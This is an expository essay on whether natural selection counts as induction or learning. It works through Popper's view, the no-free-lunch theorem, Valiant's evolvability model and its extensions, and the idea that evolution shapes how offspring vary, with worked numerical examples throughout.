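Popper endorsed Campbell's theory, which is awkward because Campbell put it forward as the basis of all "inductive achievements", whereas Popper denied that there was any induction to explain. Campbell thought that organisms really do learn about the world, through blind trial and retention. His theory therefore gives better support to the claim that selection can achieve what people credit to induction than to the claim that selection has nothing to do with induction.

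Nielson and Elton apply a modified version of trial and error to machine learning. Their scheme has five steps: start with a problem, produce candidate solutions, measure how well each one does, keep the better ones, and repeat. They drop the word "blind" and allow candidates to come from any source. By this standard, the usual training of a neural network is one search inside another. The outer search tries different training settings. The inner search is gradient descent, which adjusts all of a model's parameters at once in the direction that most reduces its error. Each step of gradient descent corrects the last one, so it counts as trial and error only because the scheme no longer requires blindness.

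Masrani objects that a scheme this broad excludes almost nothing. Nielson and Elton had offered the naive Bayes classifier as a method that involves no selection. This simple program sorts items into categories by multiplying probabilities. Masrani rewrites it to fit their five steps by having it propose each category in turn, compute its score and keep the highest. If even this counts as selection, we learn little about how a method works by calling it selective.

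In his reply, Nielson explains that he was looking for a counterexample to Campbell, and he points to a better one. Suppose weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms stretch a spring by 2, 4 and 7 centimetres. The straight line through zero that fits these measurements best, in the sense of having the smallest total squared error, has a slope of

(1 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 7) ÷ (1² + 2² + 3²) = 31 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.21.

The line predicts that 4 kilograms will stretch the spring by about 8.9 centimetres. The formula goes directly from the observed cases to a prediction about an unobserved one, without comparing rival slopes. Gradient descent would reach the same slope by repeated adjustment, and Nielson and Elton note that people prefer it for large problems because the direct calculation takes too much computation. They conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to regard variation and selection as the only source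 of knowledge. If so, trial and error is one of several ways to learn from experience, though whether it is inductive remains open.

### The exchange of 2008

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essays argued about this in 2008. In *Against Modal Logics* (2008), Yudkowsky had complained that modern philosophy was of little use to people trying to build minds. Brian Scurfield, a defender of Popper, asked another commenter on that essay whether evolution depended on induction, or whether some processes could generate knowledge without it.

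One commenter replied that evolution is "a crude form of inductive optimization" that keeps the DNA sequences that worked last time. The commenter considered it cruder than human reasoning because it works only on DNA and cannot detect simpler and more general facts, such as the equations of physics. The commenter also claimed that no process can generate knowledge without either a built-in preference among hypotheses or an assumption that the world is regular.

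Scurfield answered that evolution is simply trial and error, and that the claim about regularity assumed what it was meant to prove. He asked how people had come to know about induction. They could not have learned about it by induction, he argued, so there must be at least one other route to knowledge. The argument has some force against anyone who thinks that every rule of learning needs support from earlier learning. Yudkowsky's account in *Complexity and Intelligence* avoids this regress, because natural selection needed no evidence that keeping what works was a good policy. But this reply supports part of Scurfield's point, since it means that learning starts with a process that follows a rule without any reason to trust it. Popper had said much the same about guesses.

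Another participant in the thread stated the Popperian position more exactly, writing that copying genes does not by itself add to a species' implicit knowledge of its surroundings. On this account, mutations supply new guesses, selection reduces the number of false ones, and this trial and error increases the knowledge in the genes without induction. Removing wrong answers is therefore part of how knowledge grows, as in twenty questions. The comment differs from the inductive view only in denying that the process is inductive.

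Commenters also disagreed about whether natural selection makes predictions. One said that it does, and that its failures show only that it predicts imperfectly. Another replied that broadleaf trees drop their leaves in autumn without believing that winter is coming. He called this behaviour "postdictive", meaning that it copies an accident that once succeeded, and said that selection had worked for a very long time before there were brains to make predictions. Similarly, he said, when he gets out of bed he acts as if the floor will still be there, but he has never considered the alternative, let alone ruled it out by induction.

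The comment about trees is right that next winter cannot affect this autumn's leaves and that earlier winters fully explain the tree's behaviour. But the past also fully explains a human forecast, so this does not distinguish the tree from a forecaster. They differ because the forecaster holds a claim about the coming winter, which she can compare with other claims and give up, whereas the tree only responds to shortening days. If someone moved it to a country with the same change in day length but no cold season, it would go on dropping its leaves. Its behaviour suits a future in which short days precede frost, but neither the tree nor its ancestors had to represent that future.

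### Trial and error within a lifetime

Psychologists count trial and error in animals as learning, which gives the inductive side one of its better arguments. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch, bite and push at random until it happened to work the catch. It escaped faster over many trials, but it improved gradually and never seemed to suddenly understand how the box worked. Thorndike drew the law of effect from such experiments, according to which a response that satisfies an animal in some situation becomes more likely when the situation recurs.

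In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner made the link to evolution explicit, arguing that one kind of cause operates at three levels. Natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes an individual's behaviour, and a similar process shapes the practices of a culture. At each level, past consequences explain what looks like purpose. If a cat that comes to press the lever has learned from past success, there seems to be no reason to deny that a lineage that comes to resist a drug has done so too.

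The likeness is mathematical as well as verbal. In a simple model of the law of effect, an animal tries a response, and the probability of that response then moves towards 1 by a fraction equal to the reward. Suppose pressing a lever brings a reward of 0.2 and scratching the wall brings 0.1, and the cat starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If it presses, the probability of pressing rises to 0.6. If it scratches, the probability of pressing falls to 0.45. The average of the two outcomes is 0.525, and in general

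average change = present probability × (reward − average reward).

This is how the replicator equation changes a type's share, except that the replicator equation also divides by the mean.

The cat should be compared with a population of bacteria, not with a single bacterium. The mix of responses that the cat produces changes, as does the mix of types in a population. The cat persists and improves while no bacterium does, but no single press of the lever improves either.

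A better answer is that food, for the cat, is a sign of reproductive success, because animals that found food satisfying left more offspring. The cat's nervous system has to detect this sign and change its behaviour in response, and that extra step can fail, as when brain damage leaves a cat able to eat but unable to learn. A population has no sign to respond to, because leaving more offspring is itself the increase in a type's share, just as a fund that grows faster becomes a larger part of someone's savings. This argument has some force, but a population also depends on a step that can fail. Heredity plays part of the role that memory plays in a cat, since a successful type would gain nothing in the next generation if offspring did not resemble their parents.

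Popper could accept the whole comparison. Masrani quotes him as insisting that he had never denied that people learn from experience. He rejected the theory that they do so by generalising from repetition, and he would have described the cat as dropping one useless movement after another. The gradual improvement Thorndike observed fits that description about as well as it fits the idea that each success strengthens the right response. So the argument from reinforcement gives a good reason to call selection a form of learning if the cat's behaviour is learning, but it doesn't settle whether that learning is inductive.

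### What keeping the survivors takes for granted

Skinner observed that behaviour produced by natural selection works well only in conditions fairly similar to those that selected it. Defenders of the inductive view's main reply to Popper is that keeping what survived helps only if the world stays much the same, so a process that keeps survivors relies on the assumption that Hume found impossible to justify.

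A meadow with two types of annual plant illustrates this reliance. The wet type leaves two offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, and the dry type does the reverse. They start in equal numbers. After a wet year, the wet type makes up 2/3 of the meadow. If the second year is also wet, mean fitness is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. If it is dry, mean fitness is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. Mean fitness would be 3/2 in either case if the two types were still equal in number, so selection in the first year raises mean fitness if the second year is wet and lowers it if the second year is dry.

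If wet and dry years alternate, each dry year restores the equal shares, so the population multiplies by 3/2 × 4/3 = 2 every two years. A population with equal shares every year would multiply by 3/2 × 3/2 = 2.25 in two years. Plants could achieve this without outside help if every parent produced half its seeds in each form. The table shows how much each population grows in ten years.

| Years out of ten | With selection | With equal shares every year |
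|---|---|---|
| 10 wet | 512.5-fold | 57.7-fold |
| 7 wet, 3 dry | 68-fold | 57.7-fold |
| 6 wet, 4 dry | 40-fold | 57.7-fold |
| 5 wet, 5 dry | 32-fold | 57.7-fold |

The order of the years doesn't affect these totals, because each type's total growth is the product of its growth in each year. Five wet years followed by five dry ones also end in 32-fold growth. During the wet years the selected population multiplies by 16.5, against 7.6 for the equal one. It then less than doubles during the dry years, while the equal population multiplies by 7.6 again. A long run of similar years is therefore not enough for the selected population to outgrow the equal one over the decade. At least seven of the ten years have to be of one kind.

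A third type, whose seeds grow into the dry form after a wet year and the wet form after a dry year, could exploit the alternation. In a strictly alternating climate it doubles every year and grows 1,024-fold in a decade. If it started as one plant in a thousand, it would make up about half the population after twenty years. The same rule of keeping what works, which did harm with two types, now spreads a plant that fits the pattern. But if no such type arises, the population will never benefit from the alternation. And if the climate changed so that every year was wet, the third type would always be in the wrong form and leave one offspring a year, the worst possible result.

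A decade has 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry years. With only the two original types, the selected population grows more than the population with equal shares in 352 of them and less in the other 672. Its average lead is larger than its average shortfall, though, and over all 1,024 sequences both populations grow by exactly the same average factor, 57.7.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The tie in the meadow resembles a more general result, one that the comment about "inductive optimization" relied on. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and consider every function *f* that gives each candidate a score. A search method tests *m* different candidates, choosing each one in the light of the scores so far. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any sequence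 of scores *d*,

Σ P(*d* given *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* given *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over all the functions *f*. Averaged over every possible problem, then, each method is as likely as the other to get any particular run of good and bad scores.

An example with three candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from candidates to scores. Candidates 1 and 2 are similar, like an organism and a slight mutant, and candidate 3 is very different. Both methods start with candidate 1. The first method stays close to success by trying candidate 2 after a 1 and candidate 3 after a 0. The second does the opposite.

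| Scores of candidates 1, 2, 3 | Second score, staying close to success | Second score, doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method gets a good second score in four of the eight cases. Moving away from success works as well as staying near it because, whatever candidate 1 scored, each of the other candidates scores 1 in exactly half of the remaining functions.

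The result changes if similar candidates have similar scores. In the four functions where candidates 1 and 2 score the same, the method that stays close to success gets a good second score three times and the opposite method only once. In the other four functions, these counts are reversed.

The result therefore depends on averaging uniformly over all eight functions. Giving them equal weight treats every score as the toss of a fair coin, so one candidate's score carries no information about any other's, and no method can learn from past scores. Wolpert and Macready's theorem shows that a method that does better than its rivals must owe its advantage to the problems it faces. It does not show that scores in the actual world are unrelated in this way.

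Scurfield asked whether the assumptions of such theorems had themselves been justified by induction. The assumptions need no such justification, because the theorems are only about what follows if all functions count equally. The further claim that evolution faces regular problems does need evidence, because it is a claim about the world.

The theorem is also relevant to a criticism of Popper. *The magic of Popper vs. the magic of Darwin* points out that infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, including absurd ones that add a random prediction to the existing data, and that Popper does not explain why scientists test some and ignore the rest. In biology, copying does much to narrow the possibilities that get tested. Most mutants differ only slightly from parents that survived long enough to reproduce, so most new variants resemble ones that have already succeeded. This helps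 where similar organisms have similar fitness, as in the four favourable functions, but is a handicap elsewhere. Blind variation therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some possibilities over others, even though no mutation arises because it would help.

### Whether relying on regularity is induction

Supporters of the inductive view consider this reliance central. Genes that helped the parents also help the offspring because the laws of physics do not change between generations, and a cell in familiar conditions usually does well to repeat its earlier response. A person who learns from experience benefits from the same constancy. Supporters argue that human learning therefore depends on the same assumption that is implicit in selection, and that both are justified by the assumption's success so far in this universe.

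Something can rely on regularity without being inductive. A stone bridge stands only as long as stone keeps its strength. The engineer who designed it may have concluded that stone will do so, but the bridge has not. Likewise, saying that selection "assumes" a regular world may mean only that selection would fail in an irregular one.

Under selection, the traits that a population carries into the future depend on how they did in the past. If the first year in the meadow had been dry, the dry type would have spread instead. The bridge, by contrast, would be the same whatever had happened to earlier bridges, unless an engineer had taken note. This dependence on results makes selection resemble the simplest inductive rule, which is to expect more of the same. Both also fail in an alternating climate, where a forecaster who always expects next year's weather to match this year's will be wrong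 every time, and selection between the two plants does harm.

Popper described such a device in a passage that Masrani quotes from *Realism and the Aim of Science*. Balls of different metals and colours roll past a machine, one every second. The builder of this small world has made it obey certain laws, such as that steel balls always come in threes. The machine has detectors and counters, and its builder has adjusted it to the kind of law the world may contain, though not to the actual laws. Popper agreed that it could find simple regularities and so learn from experience, and he was willing to call it an inductive machine. But he said it would succeed only because its makers had given it a suitable world, and that "we cannot find out by induction whether the objective conditions are appropriate".

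Much of the dispute comes from using "induction" in two senses. In the first, it is a procedure that carries past results over to new cases and works when the world is suitably regular. Yudkowsky's phrase "keep what works" describes such a procedure. Popper allowed that machines could perform it, and he had no reason to deny it to natural selection. In the second sense, induction is an argument that justifies belief in a general law. Hume's objection applies to this kind of induction, and Popper's refutation was aimed at it, but natural selection involves no such argument and no beliefs to justify.

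Disagreement remains over where the procedure gets its categories. Forrester cites Popper's argument that nobody can count repetitions without first deciding what counts as the same event, and that induction cannot supply that decision. The builder of Popper's machine settled this by choosing its detectors, while in the meadow it is settled by the plants' structure. Two wet years may differ in temperature, wind and the number of insects, but they are the same for selection if each type leaves the same number of offspring in both. The third type responds differently to a wet year after a dry one than to a wet year after a wet one, and selection among the first two types could not have produced that distinction. So the Popperians are right that selection did not derive its categories from repeated experience. However, human learners and statistical methods also start with categories they did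 not derive in this way, so this does not distinguish selection from them.

Danny Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, argues that Popper solved the problem of induction but not the pragmatic problem of why anyone should act on a theory merely because it has survived. The tests a bridge has passed can help a traveller judge whether it will hold today only if the past is some guide to the present. Similarly, the plants left after a run of wet years survived because they suited those years, and whether they will do well in the next one depends on the weather. The traveller can look for another way across, but the plants' seeds will grow into whatever forms they have inherited.

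## The view that evolution is a restricted kind of learning

Whether the plants in the meadow do well next year depends on how next year's weather relates to the weather that selected them. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) explicitly assumes that the conditions a population has met and those it will meet are random draws from the same source. In the model Valiant builds on this assumption, mutation and selection can learn, but they can learn less than someone who can study examples one at a time.

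### Learning from random examples

In 1984 Valiant proposed a definition of learning that computer scientists now call probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. Suppose a woman picks mushrooms at random in a forest, and an expert tells her which are edible. She has to find a rule for sorting further mushrooms from the same forest. Her rule need only be approximately correct, so it may be wrong about a small fraction, ε, of them. She may also fail altogether if her sample is misleading, but the probability of this must be small, so her rule is probably approximately correct.

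She knows in advance that the true rule belongs to some class, such as rules that call a mushroom edible if it has every feature on a certain list. A class is PAC-learnable if a single method works for every rule in the class and every mix of mushrooms, in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and *n*, the number of features. With 50 features, the polynomial *n*² is 2,500, whereas 2ⁿ, which is not a polynomial, is more than a thousand trillion.

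The definition includes the test of generalisation, because the rule has to work on mushrooms the woman has not seen. It does not guarantee that the rule will work in a different forest, and it does not solve Hume's problem of induction.

### How Valiant's model works

In Valiant's model, a circuit in the organism takes the place of the rule. It might control whether a bacterium switches on its drug pump. The circuit has *n* inputs, each either high (+1) or low (−1), which could stand for whether the cell is making each of *n* proteins. An *ideal function* gives the best response to every combination of inputs. The organism gains a point whenever its circuit responds as the ideal function would and loses a point whenever it does not. A circuit's performance is its average score:

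performance = sum over all conditions of (ideal response × circuit's response × probability of the condition).

This is the share of conditions in which the circuit is right minus the share in which it is wrong, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Each generation then has four steps.

1. A mutation procedure produces a limited pool of variants of the current circuit.
2. The current circuit and each variant meet a number of random conditions, and each gets an average score.
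3. A variant is beneficial if it beats the current circuit by at least a set margin, called the tolerance. It is neutral if the two scores differ by less than that.
4. If there are any beneficial variants, one of them becomes the new circuit. Otherwise a neutral one does, and the current circuit itself counts as neutral. The choice is random, weighted by how often mutation produces each variant.

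The tolerance guards against chance errors in a circuit's score. Over 1,000 conditions, the probability that the score falls below the circuit's true performance by 0.125 or more is less than 0.0005, so with a tolerance of that size, a large improvement would seldom be mistaken for none.

Like the technician who picks one surviving colony, the model retains variants without reweighting them. A variant that improves performance by 0.5 is no more likely to survive than one that improves it by 0.2, as long as both exceed the tolerance. Selection can therefore produce generalisation without following the replicator equation.

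A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if a single mutation procedure can, with high probability, bring the circuit within ε of perfect performance for every ideal function in the class and from any starting circuit. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations must be bounded by polynomials in *n* and 1/ε. Biologists use "evolvability" differently, to mean a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

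The main restriction in Valiant's model is that only the overall score of each variant affects what happens next, whereas a PAC learner can use a single mistake to work out which part of its rule to change. For example, a bacterium that dies because its pump stayed off leaves no record of which input caused the error. Valiant justifies the restriction on the grounds that the relation between genes and behaviour may be too complicated for mutation to exploit.

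### A target that selection can climb towards

Suppose there are three inputs, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the pump should be on only when x₁ and x₂ are both high. This rule is a *monotone conjunction*, a rule that requires every input on a list to be high. The pump should be on in two of the eight combinations. A circuit that always switches it on is therefore right twice and wrong six times, and its performance is 2/8 − 6/8 = −0.5.

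| Circuit switches the pump on | Conditions right, out of 8 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| always | 2 | −0.5 |
| if x₃ is high | 4 | 0 |
| if x₁ is high | 6 | 0.5 |
| if x₁ and x₃ are high | 6 | 0.5 |
| if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are high | 7 | 0.75 |
| if x₁ and x₂ are high | 8 | 1 |

Mutations add an input to the list, remove one, or swap one for another. A population that starts with "always" could pass through "x₃", "x₁ and x₃" and "x₁, x₂ and x₃" to reach the target, improving by at least 0.25 each time. Adding x₃ helps at first, even though the ideal response doesn't depend on it, because the pump should usually be off and requiring x₃ makes it come on less often. Once x₁ and x₂ are both on the list, x₃ only causes mistakes, so a variant without it does better. For any circuit other than the target, at least one mutation improves performance.

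### A target that gives no direction

Suppose instead that the pump should be on when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is high. This is a *parity function*, which is on when an odd number of the inputs on some list are high. Three inputs allow eight lists, counting the empty one. Every parity function with the wrong list is right in exactly four of the eight conditions. For example, a circuit that responds to x₁ alone is right whenever x₂ is low and wrong whenever x₂ is high. The correct parity function therefore scores 1 and the other seven score 0, so a list one change away from the target scores no better than one that shares no inputs with it.

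Someone who could study individual conditions could learn this target easily. If the pump should be on when x₁ is the only high input, then x₁ is on the list. Checking x₂ and x₃ the same way completes the list after three examples. With random conditions, each example gives an equation about which inputs are on the list, and a computer can solve such equations quickly.

The population could also try circuits that are not parities. For example, a circuit that keeps the pump on unless both x₁ and x₂ are high has a performance of 0.5 against this target. But such clues become too rare as the number of inputs grows. For any circuit, the squares of its performances against all possible parity targets add up to 1. A circuit can therefore have a performance of 0.01 or more, positive or negative, against at most 10,000 targets. With 50 inputs there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ targets. If a population tried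 a billion circuits and could not detect anything smaller than 0.01, it would get a signal for at most 10¹³ targets, less than one per cent of the total. For the rest, all the circuits would look equally good.

Valiant proves that parities are not evolvable under any mutation procedure when all conditions are equally likely. He grants that parities may seem biologically unnatural and replies that his theory predicts this. The prediction is not a strong test of the theory, since few people would have expected a cell to need a parity of 50 proteins even without it.

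### What can evolve

Valiant also proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable for any number of inputs when all conditions are equally likely. The proof generalises the climb in the table. Very long lists of inputs hardly matter, because a rule that requires 20 high inputs applies in only about one in a million conditions. For shorter lists, as long as a required input is missing, adding it or substituting it for an unnecessary one always improves performance detectably. Any change that leaves fewer required inputs on the list lowers performance too much to survive. Once the list contains every required input, the only beneficial mutations remove unnecessary ones. The theorem also covers monotone disjunctions, which respond when any input on a list is high.

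The circuits in this proof come from trial and error, as Popper's followers would expect, but the outcome meets the definition of learning from examples. Any evolvable class is also PAC-learnable, since a computer with random examples could calculate each variant's score and simulate the whole process. The evolved circuit also generalises well. With 50 inputs, a population that has met a billion conditions has met only about one in a million of the possible ones, yet the circuit is right in nearly all the others. The guarantee holds only if the ideal function belongs to the class, so it depends on the problem, as with the no-free-lunch theorem.

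A polynomial bound can also be very large. In Valiant's proof, the number of experiences for each variant grows as the sixth power of *n*/ε. For ten inputs and an ε of 0.1, that is a trillion, before multiplying by a constant. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not show that a small population of slow-breeding animals could evolve even a modest circuit.

#### Learning from average agreement

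The computer scientist Michael Kearns had earlier defined a kind of learner that has no access to individual examples and instead makes *statistical queries*. Each query returns the fraction of examples that have some property, accurate to within a set tolerance. The property may concern the inputs alone, such as whether more than half of them are high. A *correlational* statistical query returns only the average agreement between a given function and the ideal one, which is what a circuit's performance measures.

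In *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2018), Feldman cites his 2008 proof that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can learn efficiently from correlational queries. One half is straightforward, because such a learner can imitate evolution by querying the performance of every variant. The other half requires a mutation procedure that imitates the learner. Roughly, a mutation adds a little of the function the learner is querying to the circuit, the variant does better only if that function agrees with the ideal one, and the genome records the result, which affects the next mutation. Feldman notes that the known constructions rely on the model allowing small losses in performance, which he calls "somewhat unnatural".

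If the probabilities of the conditions are fixed in advance, every class that is learnable from statistical queries is evolvable despite the restriction to correlational queries, because any facts about the conditions alone can be built into the mutation procedure. The restriction matters when one procedure has to work for every distribution of conditions. Valiant considered this stronger kind of evolvability especially desirable, since a population could then keep improving after its environment changed.

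Feldman shows that conjunctions do not have this property. For each conjunction of *k* inputs, he constructs a distribution in which every condition is between a third and three times as likely as under a uniform distribution. These distortions cancel the clues that selection would otherwise use. A circuit's performance then provides no information about the conjunction unless the circuit agrees to some extent with a parity of more than *k*/3 inputs. As with the parity targets, each circuit can agree detectably with only a few of these parities. Conjunctions are therefore almost as hard for selection as parity in these environments, even though they are easy in a very similar one.

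The theorem rules out only close approximation, because correlational queries are still enough to predict a conjunction somewhat better than guessing would. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that linear separators and decision lists are not evolvable for all distributions even in this weak sense. Linear separators respond when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold, and decision lists are chains of if-then rules.

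These limits depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Feldman notes that a cell can produce intermediate amounts of a protein, and an intermediate response may well carry an intermediate penalty. Suppose the circuit's output can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the ideal response. If a mutation adds a small multiple of one input to the output, performance improves when that input matches the errors the circuit still makes. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the gain depends only on how well the input matches the ideal response, regardless of what the circuit already gets right. With graded penalties, the overall score therefore carries more information about what needs to change, though much less than gradient descent receives.

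With squared costs, Feldman proves, linear threshold functions (another name for linear separators) are evolvable for every distribution, provided that no condition falls too close to the threshold. These functions include conjunctions. If γ is the smallest distance from the threshold, some mutation always reduces the average cost by at least

ε²γ² ÷ 9*n*

until the cost falls to ε. With ten inputs and with γ and ε both equal to 0.1, this is only about a millionth, so the guarantee could take millions of generations. But it removes the barrier that Feldman's other theorem had set up. What selection can learn therefore depends partly on how the environment rewards responses that are nearly right.

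#### Recombination

The basic model has no sex, so improvements must occur one after another. Kanade (2012), in *Computational Questions in Evolution*, adds recombination and finds that, under certain definitions, it can greatly reduce the number of generations evolution needs. If some organisms have acquired x₁ and others x₂, one of their offspring can inherit both. In many cases the number of generations grows as a power of the logarithm of *n*, the number of inputs, instead of a power of *n*. For 1,000 inputs, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 100, while the square of *n* is 1,000,000. The result requires a learning method whose queries can run in parallel. Recombination speeds up learning but does not add information to the feedback, so parities still cannot be learned.

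### A simulation of the model

In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) programmed the model and ran it on six classes of target, with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 inputs. In every generation the program scored the variants on 1,000 random conditions and applied a tolerance of 0.01. A run succeeded if the circuit's performance on 5,000 separate conditions exceeded 0.95. They report 30 runs of up to 500 generations for each class and size, although elsewhere they give the limit as 1,000 generations and the number of runs as five for some experiments. The table gives their results when all conditions were equally likely. "General" conjunctions and disjunctions may require some inputs to be low, and majority functions respond when at least half of the inputs are high.

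| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions and disjunctions | Success at every size, in 1.0 to 1.2 generations on average |
| General conjunctions | Success at most sizes, but in only 80% of runs with 10 inputs, after 34 generations on average |
| General disjunctions | Success at most sizes, but in only 40% of runs with 10 inputs, after 58 generations on average |
| Majority | Steady improvement up to 30 inputs, with success in 60% of runs with 50 |
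| Parity | Success only with 5 inputs |

Neutral mutations made a large difference to the majority functions. When the program accepted only beneficial mutations, 60 per cent of runs succeeded with ten inputs and none did with 20 or more. A neutral mutation can bring the circuit within one step of an improvement, even though it does not improve the circuit itself.

The pattern agrees with the theorems, but the simulation is a weaker test of them than it seems. A conjunction of six inputs is true in one condition out of 64, so a circuit that never responds has a performance of 1 − 2/64, or about 0.97, and counts as a success. If the program included each available input in the target with a probability of one half, 98 per cent of targets contained at least six inputs when 20 were available, but only 38 per cent did when ten were. This would explain why so many runs succeeded almost at once,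 and perhaps why general conjunctions did worse with ten inputs than with 20. Fidalgo and Ye instead attribute that difference to large regions of equal performance at the smaller size.

The failure with parity is also hard to interpret. There are only 1,024 parities of ten inputs, so a program that tested three new ones per generation would have tested them all in 342 generations. The simulation's failure at this size is evidence about its search procedure, not about Valiant's theorem, which concerns what happens as the number of inputs grows. The tolerance was also small for the number of conditions. When two circuits both have a true performance of 0, a given one will appear better by 0.01 or more about four times in ten by chance. For a tolerance of 0.01, Valiant's proof would use a million conditions.

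Fidalgo and Ye say it is an open question whether general conjunctions are evolvable, but Feldman lists earlier proofs that they are evolvable when all conditions are equally likely.

The circuit that never responds also shows a weakness in how the model measures success. Staying off may be the correct response for a pump 97 per cent of the time, yet the bacterium still dies when the drug arrives. *Evolvability* (Valiant 2006), an earlier version of the paper, mentions that one could give some conditions more weight than others. The distribution theorems suggest that this would matter, since changing the weights has much the same effect as changing how often each condition occurs.

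### What the model leaves out

In the model, a single circuit survives each generation, and every variant encounters enough conditions to show how well it performs. In a real population, many variants coexist, and a new mutation usually begins in one organism, which may die by accident before the mutation has any effect. In his earlier version, Valiant answers that the same mutation may occur in many individuals, or that one mutation may spread through reproduction. In the later version, he adds that the genomes of a whole population can be treated as one long genome, with most of it held in reserve.

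Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved a result about more realistic populations in *Satisfiability and Evolution*. They study organisms that recombine and have a small advantage if their genes satisfy some logical condition, and show that a population of polynomial size almost surely ends up consisting entirely of organisms that satisfy it. The time this takes depends on what fraction of organisms satisfied the condition at the start, so the result is useful if one in a thousand did but not if one in 2⁵⁰ did. Objections about populations mainly bear on how much selection can learn in a given time, and give no reason to deny that it learns.

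The fixed target is a more serious idealisation, because in nature the best response often changes, sometimes because other organisms have evolved. Kanade showed in 2012 that a class evolvable for a fixed target remains evolvable if the target drifts slowly enough. For larger changes, Valiant proposes that evolution proceeds in stages, each with its own ideal function, and that the circuits from one stage supply inputs to the next. For example, the parity of two inputs is the rule "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", which is the same as "x₁ or x₂, but not both". A lineage that already had circuits for "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ and x₂" could combine them to compute this rule. By repeating the process, it could reach a parity of 50 inputs that could never have evolved in a single stage.

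But each intermediate circuit has to be useful in its own right, and the theorems do not guarantee that the environment will reward the right ones in the right order. Valiant attributes the sequence to a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and the results of earlier stages. Also, even if every combination of the original inputs is equally likely, the same is not true of the outputs of evolved circuits. For example, "x₁ and x₂" is never true when "x₁ or x₂" is false. The theorem on monotone conjunctions therefore does not cover the second stage, and Feldman's negative result shows that it cannot be extended to every distribution without changing how selection scores the circuits. So the theory gives more support to the claim that selection can learn within a stage than to the claim that a long evolutionary history is a single process of learning.

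Valiant allows mutation to be any procedure that an efficient computer program could carry out, including small changes to DNA and the copying or deletion of longer stretches. This strengthens his negative results, because if no efficient procedure can evolve parities, then real mutation cannot do so within the same model. But it weakens some of the positive results, because mutation, rather than selection, may do most of the learning. In Feldman's construction, mutation carries out a learning program step by step, and selection only answers the program's queries.

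The proof for conjunctions is less open to this objection because its mutations only add, remove or swap inputs. The improvement therefore comes from selection acting on simple changes, and it is reasonable to say that the population has learned the rule. Feldman's construction, by contrast, passes the test of informed variation, because the results of past trials, stored in the genome, determine which variants come up next. Bacteria with fixed error rates have no such mechanism, and the model assumes the mutation procedure without explaining how a lineage could have acquired it.

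## The view that evolution learns by changing how offspring vary

Valiant took a useful mutation procedure as given. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry suggest where one could come from. They argue that evolution, like a learner, can gain knowledge from past experience and use it to direct what comes next. Watson, Mills and colleagues set out the reasoning at length in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015).

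A mutation changes DNA, but selection acts on traits, such as the length of a beak. Development, the process by which an embryo grows into an adult, determines which traits a mutation affects and how. Genes control development, so selection can alter it. Later mutations may then produce more of the combinations of traits that helped an organism's ancestors, even though each mutation still occurs regardless of whether it would be useful.

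The argument requires that a gene's effects can evolve, and Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) review evidence that they can. Depending on an organism's other genes, the same gene variant may shift two traits in the same direction, shift them in opposite directions, or affect only one.

### A link between two traits

Suppose the upper and lower halves of a bird's beak each have a length between −1, the shortest possible, and 1, the longest. Gene 1 contributes *g*₁ to the upper half and gene 2 contributes *g*₂ to the lower half. Neither contribution can go beyond 0.5 in either direction. A link of strength *b* lets each gene affect the other half as well:

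upper = *g*₁ + *b* × *g*₂

lower = *g*₂ + *b* × *g*₁

Birds that feed from deep flowers do best with both halves long, and birds that crack seeds do best with both halves short. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the best lengths for the two halves, each either 1 or −1, let

fitness = ½ + (*s*₁ × upper + *s*₂ × lower) ÷ 4.

Selection then builds the link in four steps.

1. At first there is no link and the birds feed from flowers. Selection raises *g*₁ and *g*₂ to 0.5, which gives a fitness of 0.75.
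2. A mutation creates a link of 0.1. Both halves lengthen to 0.55 and fitness rises to 0.775, so the link spreads.
3. Seeds replace the flowers, and selection lowers *g*₁ and *g*₂ to −0.5. The link now makes both halves shorter than the genes could on their own, and it again raises fitness from 0.75 to 0.775.
4. As flowers and seeds alternate, selection favours stronger links until *b* reaches 1. Both halves can then reach the best length for either food.

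The link spreads because it improves the bird's current beak, but it also changes what later mutations do. The table shows the effect of a mutation that raises *g*₁ by 0.1.

| Link | Change in upper half | Change in lower half | Fitness gain if both should lengthen | Fitness gain if only the upper should lengthen and the lower should shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
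| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

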